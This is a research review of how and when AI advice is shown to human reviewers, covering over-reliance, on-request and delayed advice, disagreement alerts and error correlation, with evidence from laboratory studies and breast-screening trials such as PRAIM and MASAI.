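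The researchers calculated that accuracy on the emails would have risen from 82% to 85% if the AI's verdict had replaced people's answers wherever the rule showed it, so people lost some right answers by ignoring the advice. But this gain comes from obeying an AI that was nearly always right. Among the email judgments used to compare how people handled advice, the AI was wrong in only 75 of 1,227. In those 75, people with machine-chosen advice were right more often than people who had requested it. That is too few cases for a firm conclusion, but the pattern is consistent with the idea that resisting advice lowers accuracy and also preserves some ability to catch errors.

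Another possible advantage of machine-chosen help was that people's confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. In the email task, people who received machine-chosen help were 0.71 points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.43 points for people who requested help.

When the rule withheld help, the screen showed a message that the AI had determined that "assistance is not required". This is misleading, because the rule also withholds help when the advice would make the reviewer worse or when the budget would be better used on other cases. A reviewer who takes the message as reassurance, as can happen when a low-confidence warning is missing, may be less careful with an email that is hard for everyone.

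### Earlier rules and what they measured

Noti and Chen (2022) showed in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* that a program can learn when to give advice. Each of their 1,096 participants assessed 50 criminal defendants, estimating the risk that each defendant would break the terms of pretrial release. Participants always gave their own estimate first. The learned rule compared it with an algorithm's estimate and showed the algorithm's only if it was likely to be more accurate. The program learned this rule from 6,250 estimates that 250 other people had made alone.

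The table compares five ways of advising. The score is one minus the squared error, so higher is better. The last column shows how much the distribution of people's first estimates differed from that of the algorithm's, measured by KL divergence. Zero means the two were identical.

| When the algorithm's estimate appeared | Score of final estimates | Difference between first estimates and the algorithm's |
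|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 0.92 |
| At random | 0.755 | 0.52 |
| Always | 0.770 | 0.32 |
| When the learned rule chose | 0.781 | 0.47 |
| Whenever it really was more accurate | 0.825 | 0.41 |

The learned rule beat constant advice, although it was right about when to advise only 74% of the time. The bottom row uses the true outcomes, which no real system could have, and shows how much the rules might still improve. By this measure, people advised by the learned rule did slightly worse than the algorithm alone, which scored 0.801.

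The last column is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring independence. People who always saw the algorithm's estimates began to make similar estimates themselves, before seeing its advice on a new case. For example, the algorithm never put the risk at zero, but unaided people did so for 10.5% of defendants, and these estimates were more accurate than their others. People who always saw the algorithm's estimates almost stopped doing this. People under the learned rule still gave an estimate of zero 11% of the time, so selective advice seems to have preserved this strength of unaided judgment.

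This is only indirect evidence, because two judges can use the same range of numbers without being wrong about the same defendants, and vice versa. The study didn't report the correlation between the judges' errors, which would have shown directly whether they made the same mistakes.

The learned rule also changed the kind of errors people made. When the researchers counted estimates above 30% as high-risk, people under the learned rule wrongly labelled 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms, compared with 38% under constant advice. But they missed 51% of the defendants who broke their terms, compared with 42% under constant advice. A court that cares more about one of these errors could reasonably prefer the rule with the lower overall score.

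Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, tailored the rule to each participant. Participants first judged alone whether each of 20 people earned more than $50,000 a year. A program derived a set of decision rules from each participant's answers, and the participant could then correct them. The system applied the corrected rules to similar past cases with known answers to estimate how likely the participant was to be right on a new case. It compared this estimate with the AI's confidence.

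In one version, the system hid the AI's recommendation and showed only the explanation whenever it estimated that the participant was more likely to be right than the AI. In another, it asked for the participant's own answer before showing the recommendation in those cases. Accuracy was 75.4% and 76.7% respectively, compared with 72.0% for people who always saw the recommendation and its confidence, and 72.1% for people without AI. Both versions made people agree less with the AI when it was wrong. But when the system estimated that the participant was more likely to be right and the AI was also right, people did worse with the recommendation hidden than in the versions that showed it.

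The estimates of people's ability were rough, with a correlation of 0.48 between predicted and actual accuracy in a preliminary study of 30 participants. The system can therefore hide advice from a person who needs it, and showing people an estimate that they are more likely than the AI to be right can give them false confidence, so Ma and colleagues also tried versions that never displayed the estimate.

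A system can choose among several kinds of help instead of only deciding whether to advise. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained one to choose between no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, and help on request. Reinforcement learning is a method in which a program learns which actions lead to the best results, in this case from the recorded decisions of 142 people choosing exercise for fictional clients. The result to maximise was

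(1 − w) × accuracy now + w × accuracy later without help,

so a designer could set the weight w to favour right answers or learning.

In tests with 316 and 964 people, the policies designed for immediate accuracy achieved it. The policies designed for learning improved on them only in the first test, and only among people who do not much enjoy demanding thought. The researchers acknowledge that they gave the system data on whether the AI was right on each question, in place of the AI's uncertainty. No real system could have this information. It lets a policy avoid showing the AI's recommendation when it is wrong, so the accuracy results are an upper limit on what the method could do with ordinary confidence scores.

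Later work added the reviewer's time to the calculation. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, point out that advice can correct an expert's decision only by contradicting it, and that resolving contradictions takes time and effort. Suppose an AI disagrees with a doctor on a yes-or-no diagnosis, the AI has a 60% chance of being right, and the doctor accepts such advice half the time, whether or not it is right. For every 100 such cases, showing the advice would correct 30 wrong diagnoses and overturn 20 right ones. A hospital would then have to decide whether 10 more right diagnoses are worth 100 interruptions. The researchers' system learns advice suited to one expert's weaknesses and withholds it when the expected gain is too small. They tested it in simulations, using real data and models of how people take advice, so how experts would respond is not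 yet known.

### When silence makes later advice more welcome

Withholding advice on one case can change how people treat advice on the next. Noti and Chen showed some participants an algorithm's estimate at random, and those who happened to see it less often followed it more, which the researchers call a scarcity effect. When the estimate differed from their own, participants adopted the exact estimate in 68% of cases if it appeared at random, compared with 31% if it always appeared. Better selection can't explain that gap, since the random rule didn't pick cases where people needed help.

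In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested whether occasionally withholding AI advice has the same effect on everyone. Their 455 participants made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a retirement plan. For each decision, they answered, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer. For one group, the AI gave no advice on two questions chosen at random from the third to the sixth. The other group always received advice. The researchers compared how often people in each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two questions, where both groups received advice.

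| | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115 people) | 38.2% switched | 53.3% switched |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% switched | 68.1% switched |

The effect differed significantly between experts and non-experts, but the drop among non-experts could be due to chance. Experts were people who scored in roughly the top 30% on a questionnaire about their own financial skills. Actual accuracy on the questions did not predict who would respond well to silence, so people's opinion of their own ability seems to have mattered instead.

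Withholding some of the AI's advice mostly kept experts' acceptance of it from declining. On questions they had first answered wrongly, experts who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Those who sometimes received no advice accepted the advice they did get 61% of the time early on and 67% later. These percentages come from only 182 answers.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to mental effort. Experts whose AI sometimes withheld advice rated the effort of dealing with it at 2.1 on a five-point scale, while the other experts rated it at 2.6. In the researchers' statistical model, though, effort accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference in acceptance, so most of the difference needs another explanation. Scarcity doesn't seem to have made the AI look better, because the experts' confidence in its recommendations did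 not rise significantly.

The advice withheld from one group may have been part of the problem. Every question had two equally good answers. Where one group saw no advice, the other was advised to choose the alternative good answer, even if the participant had already picked a good one. An expert could easily find that annoying. The researchers found no link between how often experts encountered disagreement and how often they later accepted advice, which counts against this explanation. However, the study still compared silence with advice that was sometimes pointless.

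All of the AI's advice in this experiment was sound, so switching to it never made an answer worse. The experiment therefore can't show how the more receptive experts would treat bad advice, and their greater acceptance isn't evidence of greater independence. If they accepted bad advice at the same rates as good advice, then out of 100 correct first answers that a wrong AI contradicted, they would keep 62 when the AI always advised and 47 when it was sometimes silent. Experts might resist bad advice more strongly, but a design that makes them more willing to change their answers could well make them worse at catching the AI's errors.

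Silence raised the experts' acceptance of the AI's advice more when their first answer was wrong than when it was right, although neither increase was statistically significant by the usual standard. At best, this suggests that they could tell when their own answer was weak. The experiment gave them no chance to use the separate skill of noticing when the AI's answer was weak.

The AI was silent at random, although participants were told that it would advise when its input was judged beneficial. This was a sensible way to isolate people's reaction to silence, but participants lost good advice on two questions. A working system would ideally withhold bad advice, so its effect on accuracy could be better than in this experiment.

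### Making AI errors count in the rule

These rules are designed to improve accuracy, sometimes together with learning or lower costs. None is designed to limit error correlation, and a rule that maximises accuracy may make the reviewer less independent.

Suppose the AI is right on 90% of a group of cases. When it is right, seeing its verdict lowers the reviewer's error rate from 20% to 10%. When it is wrong, seeing the verdict raises the reviewer's error rate from 40% to 70%. The overall error rate falls from 22% to 16%, so VoI is 0.06 and, under the rule, the reviewer sees the verdict. But the reviewer now catches 30 of every 100 AI errors instead of 60, and the correlation between the reviewer's errors and the AI's rises from 0.14 to 0.49.

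A hospital or fact-checking service that wants a second check could give more weight to mistakes that the reviewer shares with the AI. If such a mistake counts five times as much as any other, the expected loss in this example is 0.38 without the verdict and 0.44 with it. VoI is then −0.06, so the verdict is hidden under the same threshold rule. The mathematics hardly changes, but it is difficult to decide how much worse a shared mistake is and to collect enough cases on which the AI was wrong to estimate how people respond to them.

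All of these methods also require knowing how well people judge without advice, and using the methods can make this harder to measure. If a rule always shows the AI's verdict on a certain kind of email, reviewers no longer judge that kind alone, so there is no new data to show when the rule's estimates are out of date. Estimates can become outdated as reviewers gain experience. The fact-checkers in the Google DeepMind study, for example, improved so much with practice that the AI's quotations no longer helped them significantly.

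Noti and Chen asked participants for a first answer on every case. This supplies new data, but not from people unaffected by the AI, because the participants' first estimates drifted towards the algorithm's. Withholding advice at random on a small share of cases, and always withholding it from a few reviewers, would give a more reliable baseline. The random cases would keep the VoI estimates up to date, and the reviewers who never see advice would show how far everyone else's errors had moved towards the AI's.

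## Output revealed on request

A designer can put the AI's output behind a button and let reviewers decide when to look, instead of relying on a rule. How well this protects their judgment depends on what the button hides.

| What appears on request | What the reviewer sees from the start | Can the AI's answer influence the first judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation | The case alone | Not unless the reviewer asks for it straight away |
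| The explanation | The case and the recommendation | Yes |
| The AI's assessment of one spot | The case alone | Not until the reviewer has picked out the spot |

If explanations are available on request, a fact-checker might see the verdict "Accurate" immediately but have to click to see the argument behind it. Assessing one spot at a time suits images. For example, a radiologist can click on a suspicious shadow and see the computer's score for that shadow only.

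### Asking, waiting or answering first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of delaying an AI's recommendation, including a button that revealed it on request. They call these cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine for steps that interrupt a snap judgment, such as a checklist. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour, making each choice from a list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the next most carbohydrate.

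Three designs withheld the AI's suggestion and explanation at first. People had to click a button to see them in the on-demand design, give a first answer in the update design, or wait 30 seconds in the third. Two ordinary designs showed them immediately, and a further condition had no AI.

The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The figures marked "about" follow from the published ones, and the correlations come from the same formula as before.

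| When the AI's suggestion appeared | All meals | AI right | AI wrong | Error correlation (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 42% | about 40% | 49% | about −0.08 |
| Immediately | 56% | about 72% | 8% | about 0.56 |
| After a click, a first answer or a wait | 57% | about 67% | 27% | about 0.35 |

People were as accurate with delayed advice as with immediate advice, and their errors were less like the AI's. Over-reliance (agreeing with a wrong suggestion) fell from 64% to 48%. But on the meals the AI got wrong, people without AI still chose the right ingredient far more often. Delay also helped less when people had to get the replacement right too. They got both choices right on 9% of the meals the AI got wrong, compared with 3% with immediate advice and 18% without AI.

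The correlation for people without AI is slightly negative because the researchers chose which meals the AI would get wrong, and these weren't the meals that people found hard. With a real AI, the correlations would probably be higher in every row.

Buçinca and colleagues published only combined figures for the three delayed designs, including the button, and found no significant differences among them. Judging by the number of decisions they analysed, only about 44 people tried each design, so they could easily have missed a difference. They don't report how often people clicked the button. Someone who clicked as soon as each meal appeared would have had almost the same experience as someone who saw the suggestion immediately.

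One of the ordinary designs also showed the AI's confidence, but only when that confidence was low. This was a small test of the low-confidence warning, and people did no better with the warning than with the same screen without it.

The study concludes that people like the most helpful designs least. Participants did rate the delayed designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale), but their ratings of trust and of how much they would like to use the system were only slightly lower, and not significantly so. The conclusion rests mostly on a correlation: people who did well when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like the system less. That correlation could appear within any single design, because people who trust an AI are more likely to accept its mistakes.

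Delay also seemed to help some people more than others. The researchers used a short questionnaire to measure need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split participants at the median. Over-reliance fell from 77% to 57% among those who enjoy it more, and from 50% to 37% among the rest, which was not a significant drop. The share of AI errors that people corrected rose by more similar amounts, 21 percentage points in one half and 17 in the other. Only the people who enjoy effortful thinking more improved significantly when both choices had to be right. They were already better at the task, and they liked the delayed designs less than the immediate ones, while the other half had no clear preference.

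### When checking costs less than copying

People may skip an explanation because reading it isn't worth the trouble. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh effort against benefit when deciding whether to copy the AI, solve the task alone, or use the explanation to check the AI's answer.

Suppose a right answer is worth 10 points to a reviewer and the AI is right 80% of the time. A reviewer who solves the task alone or checks the AI's explanation is right 95% of the time. Copying the AI's answer is then worth 8 points on average, and doing the work is worth 9.5 points minus the effort, also measured in points. The work is worthwhile only if it takes less than 1.5 points of effort. If solving the task takes 5 and checking a long explanation takes 3, the reviewer copies. If a clearer explanation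 takes 1 to check, the reviewer checks it. If a right answer is worth 30 points, up to 4.5 points of effort is worthwhile, so the reviewer will check even the long explanation.

By the same arithmetic, reviewers have less reason to check a more accurate AI. If the AI is right 94% of the time, checking is worth at most 0.1 points, so almost no explanation is easy enough to make checking worthwhile. Copying is then sensible for a reviewer rewarded for right answers, but it doesn't help an organisation that wants someone to find the remaining errors.

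Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people followed wrong suggestions equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, the explanation reduced over-reliance. Higher pay for right answers also reduced it. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, turn-by-turn directions made no difference at any level of difficulty, presumably because following them took too much work. The simplest explanation drew the AI's path in red until it hit a barrier, then in blue, so a mistake was obvious at a glance.

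In the main comparisons, the explanation was already on the screen, so the experiments tested whether people used it but not whether they would click to see it. If the account also applies to buttons, putting the explanation behind one should increase over-reliance, because checking the recommendation becomes more work while copying it stays just as easy. Putting the recommendation behind a button should have the opposite effect, because copying it then takes slightly more work.

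Small obstacles put people off. In the study of income estimates, more than a third of those who had to click for evidence left some of it unopened. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants had to enter a code to see an AI's recommendation, and 20 of the 69 didn't see one in any of the ten rounds. Some of them may have tried and failed, because the time limit in at least one condition was so short that over half of the attempts were unsuccessful.

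### Incomplete and unread explanations

Another way to make people think is to show only part of an explanation and leave them to work out the rest. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw the AI's suggested solution, with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with none, but full explanations reduced it more.

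That is a poor result for partial explanations as a forcing device. The cost-benefit account suggests a reason. If a full explanation already makes a mistake easy to spot, removing part of it only makes checking harder. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, De Jong (2026) adds that participants worked through the explanations when they felt able to solve the problem themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. Partial explanations therefore seem to help least when people find the problem too hard. He also warns that reviewers may learn to dismiss such prompts without thinking, as people do with repeated security warnings, and notes that most studies last only one session.

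Even complete explanations often go unread. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict whether university students would drop out. Participants made a prediction, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then predicted again. In 44.8% of cases they spent less than five seconds on the AI's output. When the researchers hid an instruction inside an explanation, 87% of participants missed it.

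The hidden instruction was a harsh test because it came with the easiest case, where everyone had already answered correctly and the AI agreed. But throughout the study, people spent only about half as long on their second answer when the AI's suggestion matched their first. This is a problem for a second check, because a reviewer who makes the same mistake as the AI sees only agreement, has little reason to read further, and probably won't open an explanation that is behind a button.

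When the AI disagreed, people took longer, but the extra reading didn't always help them judge. Among participants who saw a written explanation, those with no experience of AI switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time when it was right and 73% when it was wrong. Those with experience switched 51% of the time when it was right and 37% when it was wrong. These are small subgroups in an exploratory analysis, but the inexperienced participants seem to have found the explanation persuasive whether or not it was correct.

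### Asking about one spot on a mammogram

Software that looks for breast cancer traditionally marks every suspicious region on a mammogram. These marks, called prompts, are meant to stop radiologists from overlooking something. But radiologists also often see a mass and misjudge it, and Hupse, Samulski and colleagues (2013) addressed this problem in *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography*. Their system hid its marks until the reader clicked on a region. If the computer had found something there, the mark appeared with a score for how suspicious the region was.

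Nine screening radiologists and three residents each read 200 cases, 80 of which had cancer, once with prompts and once with the interactive system. The researchers measured how well readers located cancers while keeping false alarms low, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.57 both unaided and with prompts, and rose significantly to 0.62 with the interactive system. AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* reports that readers detected 73 of the 80 cancers with the interactive system and 67 with prompts.

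According to AuntMinnieEurope, the prompts in the comparison were outlines without scores, while the interactive system gave a score for each region it revealed. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the scores rather than the clicking. Most radiologists checked only a few regions, so they saw fewer of the computer's false alarms. The researchers also think the scores were most useful when they contradicted a radiologist's impression, because the radiologist then looked more closely.

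The study measured detection, not independence, but its design does keep the reader's search independent. The computer can influence how the reader interprets a chosen spot, but not where the reader looks. But if the reader never notices a cancer, the computer's mark on it stays hidden. Clicking on a region and finding no mark could also reassure a reader who was right to suspect cancer there.

In a later experiment, Kunar (2022) tested a broader kind of request in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. She trained 20 students to look for cancers that she had inserted into one in ten mammograms. In one condition, the computer's red boxes appeared with the image. In the other, the students answered first and could then ask to see any boxes on the whole image. They asked in only 34% of cases.

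| | Boxes shown automatically | Boxes on request |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 26% | 32% |
| False alarms | 30% | 17% |

Students with the optional boxes were no better or worse overall at telling cancers from normal tissue, but they missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. They also didn't request the boxes significantly more often when a cancer was present. In a second experiment, everyone saw the boxes after giving a first answer, and this reduced misses compared with automatic boxes without adding false alarms. Students in the first experiment therefore probably missed more cancers partly because they made few requests, although Kunar had also urged the second group to take more time.

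Students raised more false alarms when a box they had requested was wrong than when a wrong box appeared automatically. They may have trusted the boxes more because they had asked for them, or they may have asked about images that were already confusing. Radiologists may well behave differently, since the students worked through 1,000 images in a session and many answered some of them in under a fifth of a second.

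### Who asks, and when

There are few figures on how often professionals open optional AI output, and rates in other groups vary widely. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), 200 people planned events such as a camping trip and could press a button for advice from GPT-4. They used it for 81% of the events. 126 people asked for advice every time, and 16 never did.

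People asked more often when they had little confidence in their own planning or a lot of confidence in the AI. Those who doubted themselves also copied the advice more closely. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports a similar pattern for visual puzzles, where people who doubted themselves accepted the AI's answer more often. Showing the AI's answer on request therefore means that people see it when they are most ready to accept it, as may have happened in the email study.

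Colombatto and colleagues removed one important step from each of the AI's plans. That step appeared in 15% of the plans by people who had asked for advice and 30% of the plans by people who hadn't. However, plans written with advice covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for the others. The advice seems to have made plans more complete while passing on the AI's omission. People chose whether to ask, so those who asked may have been weaker planners, but their stated confidence did not predict whether they included the missing step.

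When a task is hard enough, nearly everyone asks for the AI's advice, so hiding it behind a button does little to protect people from wrong advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In one experiment, participants who could press a button to see the advice did so on an average of 5.3 of the six questions. They were right 11% of the time and said "I don't know" on 2% of questions, compared with 28% and 32% for people without AI. In a separate experiment where the advice appeared automatically, accuracy was 7% and participants almost never said "I don't know".

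Losing "I don't know" answers matters in its own right, because a reviewer who declines to answer identifies a case that needs someone else's attention. Paying 10 cents for each right answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one reduced requests to 4.5 out of six and raised accuracy among people with the button to 16%. This fits the cost-benefit account, but people without AI still did much better.

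People also ask for an AI's output for reasons other than self-doubt. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, followed 52,000 online chess players who could have an AI analyse their finished games for free. Players requested analysis for 15% of games, but the most common number of requests in a player's first 50 games was zero. Skilled and motivated players asked more often, perhaps because the analysis was a way to learn rather than an answer to copy. They also improved more, but the average benefit of the analysis disappeared once the researchers accounted for motivation. A hospital that compares doctors who open an AI's output with doctors who don't could credit the AI with differences that already existed.

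Riedl and Bogert also found, using updates to the chess site as natural experiments, that AI feedback made players' strategies more alike. Reviewers who open the AI's output only after finishing a case may therefore still become less independent of each other on later cases.

When the AI's output serves as a second check, the main weakness of showing it on request is that reviewers don't ask for it when they are confidently wrong. Suppose a reviewer feels sure about 700 of 1,000 cases and unsure about the other 300. Working alone, the reviewer gets 56 of the sure cases and 120 of the unsure cases wrong. The AI is wrong on 10% of each group, and its errors are independent of the reviewer's. The reviewer asks for the AI's answer in every unsure case and always accepts it.

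The reviewer's errors fall from 176 to 86, fewer than the 100 the AI makes alone. But the reviewer now repeats all 30 of the AI's errors on the uncertain cases, so they catch 64 of the AI's 100 errors instead of 82, and the error correlation rises from zero to about 0.32. The reviewer still makes the 56 mistakes they were confident about. The AI had the right answer in about 50 of those cases, but the reviewer had no reason to ask for it.

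## Alerts raised only after the reviewer has decided

An alert can reach a reviewer who is confidently wrong and so may not press a button to see the AI's answer. The reviewer first enters a judgment without seeing any AI output. The software then compares that judgment with the AI's and shows the AI's answer only if the two conflict. The "update" designs in laboratory studies showed the AI's answer after every first judgment, even when the two agreed.

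A designer can narrow the trigger further by showing the alert only when the AI is very confident, or only for conflicts in one direction, such as when a radiologist calls a scan normal and the AI finds it suspicious. The software in Germany's breast screening programme applies both restrictions.

### The first judgment and the revised one

Suppose again that the reviewer, working alone, gets 176 of 1,000 cases wrong, that an AI gets 100 wrong, and that their errors are independent. If each case needs a yes or a no, they disagree on about 241 cases. The reviewer is wrong in 158 of these and the AI in 82. Suppose also that alerts persuade the reviewer to switch in 80% of the disagreements where the AI is right and 30% of those where it is wrong.

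| | First judgments | Final judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's errors | 176 | 74 |
| AI errors the reviewer catches | 82 of 100 | 58 of 100 |
| Error correlation (r) | 0 | 0.44 |

The alert comes too late to affect the reviewer's first judgment. The final judgments are much more accurate, but they are less independent because reviewers who change their answer always change it to the AI's.

An organisation should therefore store the reviewer's first and final judgments and a record of which alerts appeared. It needs the first judgments to tell whether a correlation of 0.44 came from the alerts or from cases that are hard for everyone. To tell whether the alerts were worth having, it can compare the first and final judgments and count the 127 errors that alerts corrected and the 25 correct answers that they made wrong.

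An alert raised after the reviewer has decided can't influence the first judgment on that case, but reviewers also learn from earlier alerts. In Noti and Chen's study of pretrial risk, people's first estimates drifted towards the algorithm's.

Evidence from screening suggests that revised judgments also need monitoring. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with nearly 55,000 women, radiologists first read the scans without the AI's results, and scans with a high AI score then went to a joint discussion. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the findings raised concerns that radiologists agreed too often with the AI's incorrect flags and too rarely with its correct ones.

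### The German safety net

In the German breast screening programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammogram. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened when 12 screening sites added AI software from the company Vara. The study, called PRAIM, covers 461,818 women screened between July 2021 and February 2023. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which says in its own publication, *PRAIM*, that 40% of Germany's screening centres now use its software.

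The software's "safety net" shows an alert if a radiologist marks a scan as normal but the AI rates it highly suspicious. The alert highlights the suspicious region, and the radiologist has to accept or reject the alert. About 1.5% of scans score high enough to qualify. The table shows what happened with these alerts among the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the software.

| Stage | Women |
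|---|---|
| AI's score was high enough for an alert | 3,959 |
| Radiologist marked the scan as normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Consensus conference recalled the woman | 541 |
| Further tests found cancer | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw. Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group. The alerts led to 12% of the cancer detections in that group.

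Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That claim may be too strong, because another radiologist also read each scan and could have flagged some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct, and finding out requires two or three years of follow-up.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Finding the extra cancers was not always a clear benefit, because more than half of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue and sometimes never does. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant.

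### A tag that radiologists see before reading

The same software also labels the least suspicious scans "normal", and radiologists see this label in their worklist before they open the scan. They can also list only the labeled scans and read them in quick succession. The label can therefore influence the radiologist's first judgment, which the safety net is designed not to influence.

Some radiologists read the tagged scans in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer at first couldn't zoom in on all four images at once, and because notes made in different viewers were awkward to display together at the consensus conference. Switching turned off the safety net for the scans most likely to need it.

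Radiologists also read tagged scans faster, taking a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for scans that had neither a tag nor a score high enough to trigger an alert. This doesn't prove that the tag made them read faster, because the tagged scans were probably easier and the researchers could record times only in Vara's viewer.

A better clue is what radiologists found in the tagged scans.

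| Scans the AI classed as normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Women recalled, per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |

At the control group's rate, the AI group would have found 36 cancers instead of 20. The tag could explain this difference by making radiologists less careful, but the difference is barely distinguishable from chance. Less careful radiologists would probably also have sent fewer tagged scans to the consensus conference, but the AI group did not. The figures are unadjusted, and radiologists in the control group may have seen the tag in the worklist too. Even if the tag caused radiologists to miss 16 cancers, that is a small number compared with the 204 found after alerts.

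### Scores first and marks later in Sweden

MASAI, a Swedish randomized trial with almost 106,000 women, used an AI called Transpara to decide how many radiologists would read each scan. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each level. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

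Radiologists in the AI group could see the AI's score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the AI also marked suspicious spots, but these marks stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on at the end of the reading. The radiologists had instructions to recall women whose scans were in the top 1% of risk, unless the AI had made an obvious mistake.

The score could influence how suspicious a radiologist was, although the marks could not influence where the radiologist looked first. The marks were available even if the radiologist had already found the same spot, so they were not disagreement alerts. The second radiologist could also see the first one's assessment, as is usual in that region, so the two readings were not independent.

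*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists found 338 cancers with AI, or 6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 262, or 5.0 per 1,000, without it. Using AI reduced the number of readings by 44% and did not significantly increase false alarms.

The final results, published in January 2026, add interval cancers, which are found between a clear screening result and the next round. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. These results showed that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse, but did not show that it was better. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5%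 of women without cancer got a clear result.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers after screening with AI and 93 after screening without it. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. If all the extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, the drop would have been much larger. Many of them would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm.

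### Neither study isolates the alert

Radiologists in PRAIM chose when to use the AI, so the scans read with and without it differed from the start. Before adjustment, the recall rate was higher with AI (44.5 per 1,000) than without it (38.4). The rate with AI was slightly lower only after the researchers adjusted for which radiologists had read each scan and whether the AI had classed it as normal. Their checks support the adjustment, but the conclusion about recalls depends entirely on it.

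MASAI avoided this problem by assigning women at random. But its AI group combined visible scores, delayed marks, a recall instruction and fewer second readings, and PRAIM combined the safety net with the "normal" tag, so neither study can show how much the timing of the AI's output contributed. A direct test would give two groups of radiologists the same AI, showing its marks to one group from the start and to the other only after a radiologist's judgment conflicted with the AI's.

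MASAI also didn't run the AI on the control group's scans during the trial, so its published results can't show how often unaided radiologists make the same mistakes as the AI.

### How easily the alert should go off

In two smaller studies, people re-examined far more scans. In the GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, senior radiologists reviewed the extra scans that the AI flagged. In a German study by Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each scan without the AI's results. Every scan with the top risk score then went to a consensus conference, where the AI's results were visible.

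| Study | Extra reviews because of the AI | Share of all women | Recalls that followed | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | 2,233 | 0.9% | 541 | 204 | 9.1 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 861 | 5.6% | 149 | 10 | 1.2 |
| GEMINI | 1,345 | 12.4% | 55 | 11 | 0.8 |

The yields aren't strictly comparable, partly because a PRAIM alert could appear before the second radiologist had read the scan. Still, the gap is so large that the threshold is probably a major cause. With a stricter threshold, GEMINI would have needed a third fewer reviews, 896 in all, and still found 10 of the 11 cancers. People also learn to dismiss alerts that are nearly always wrong, which is dangerous when one is right.

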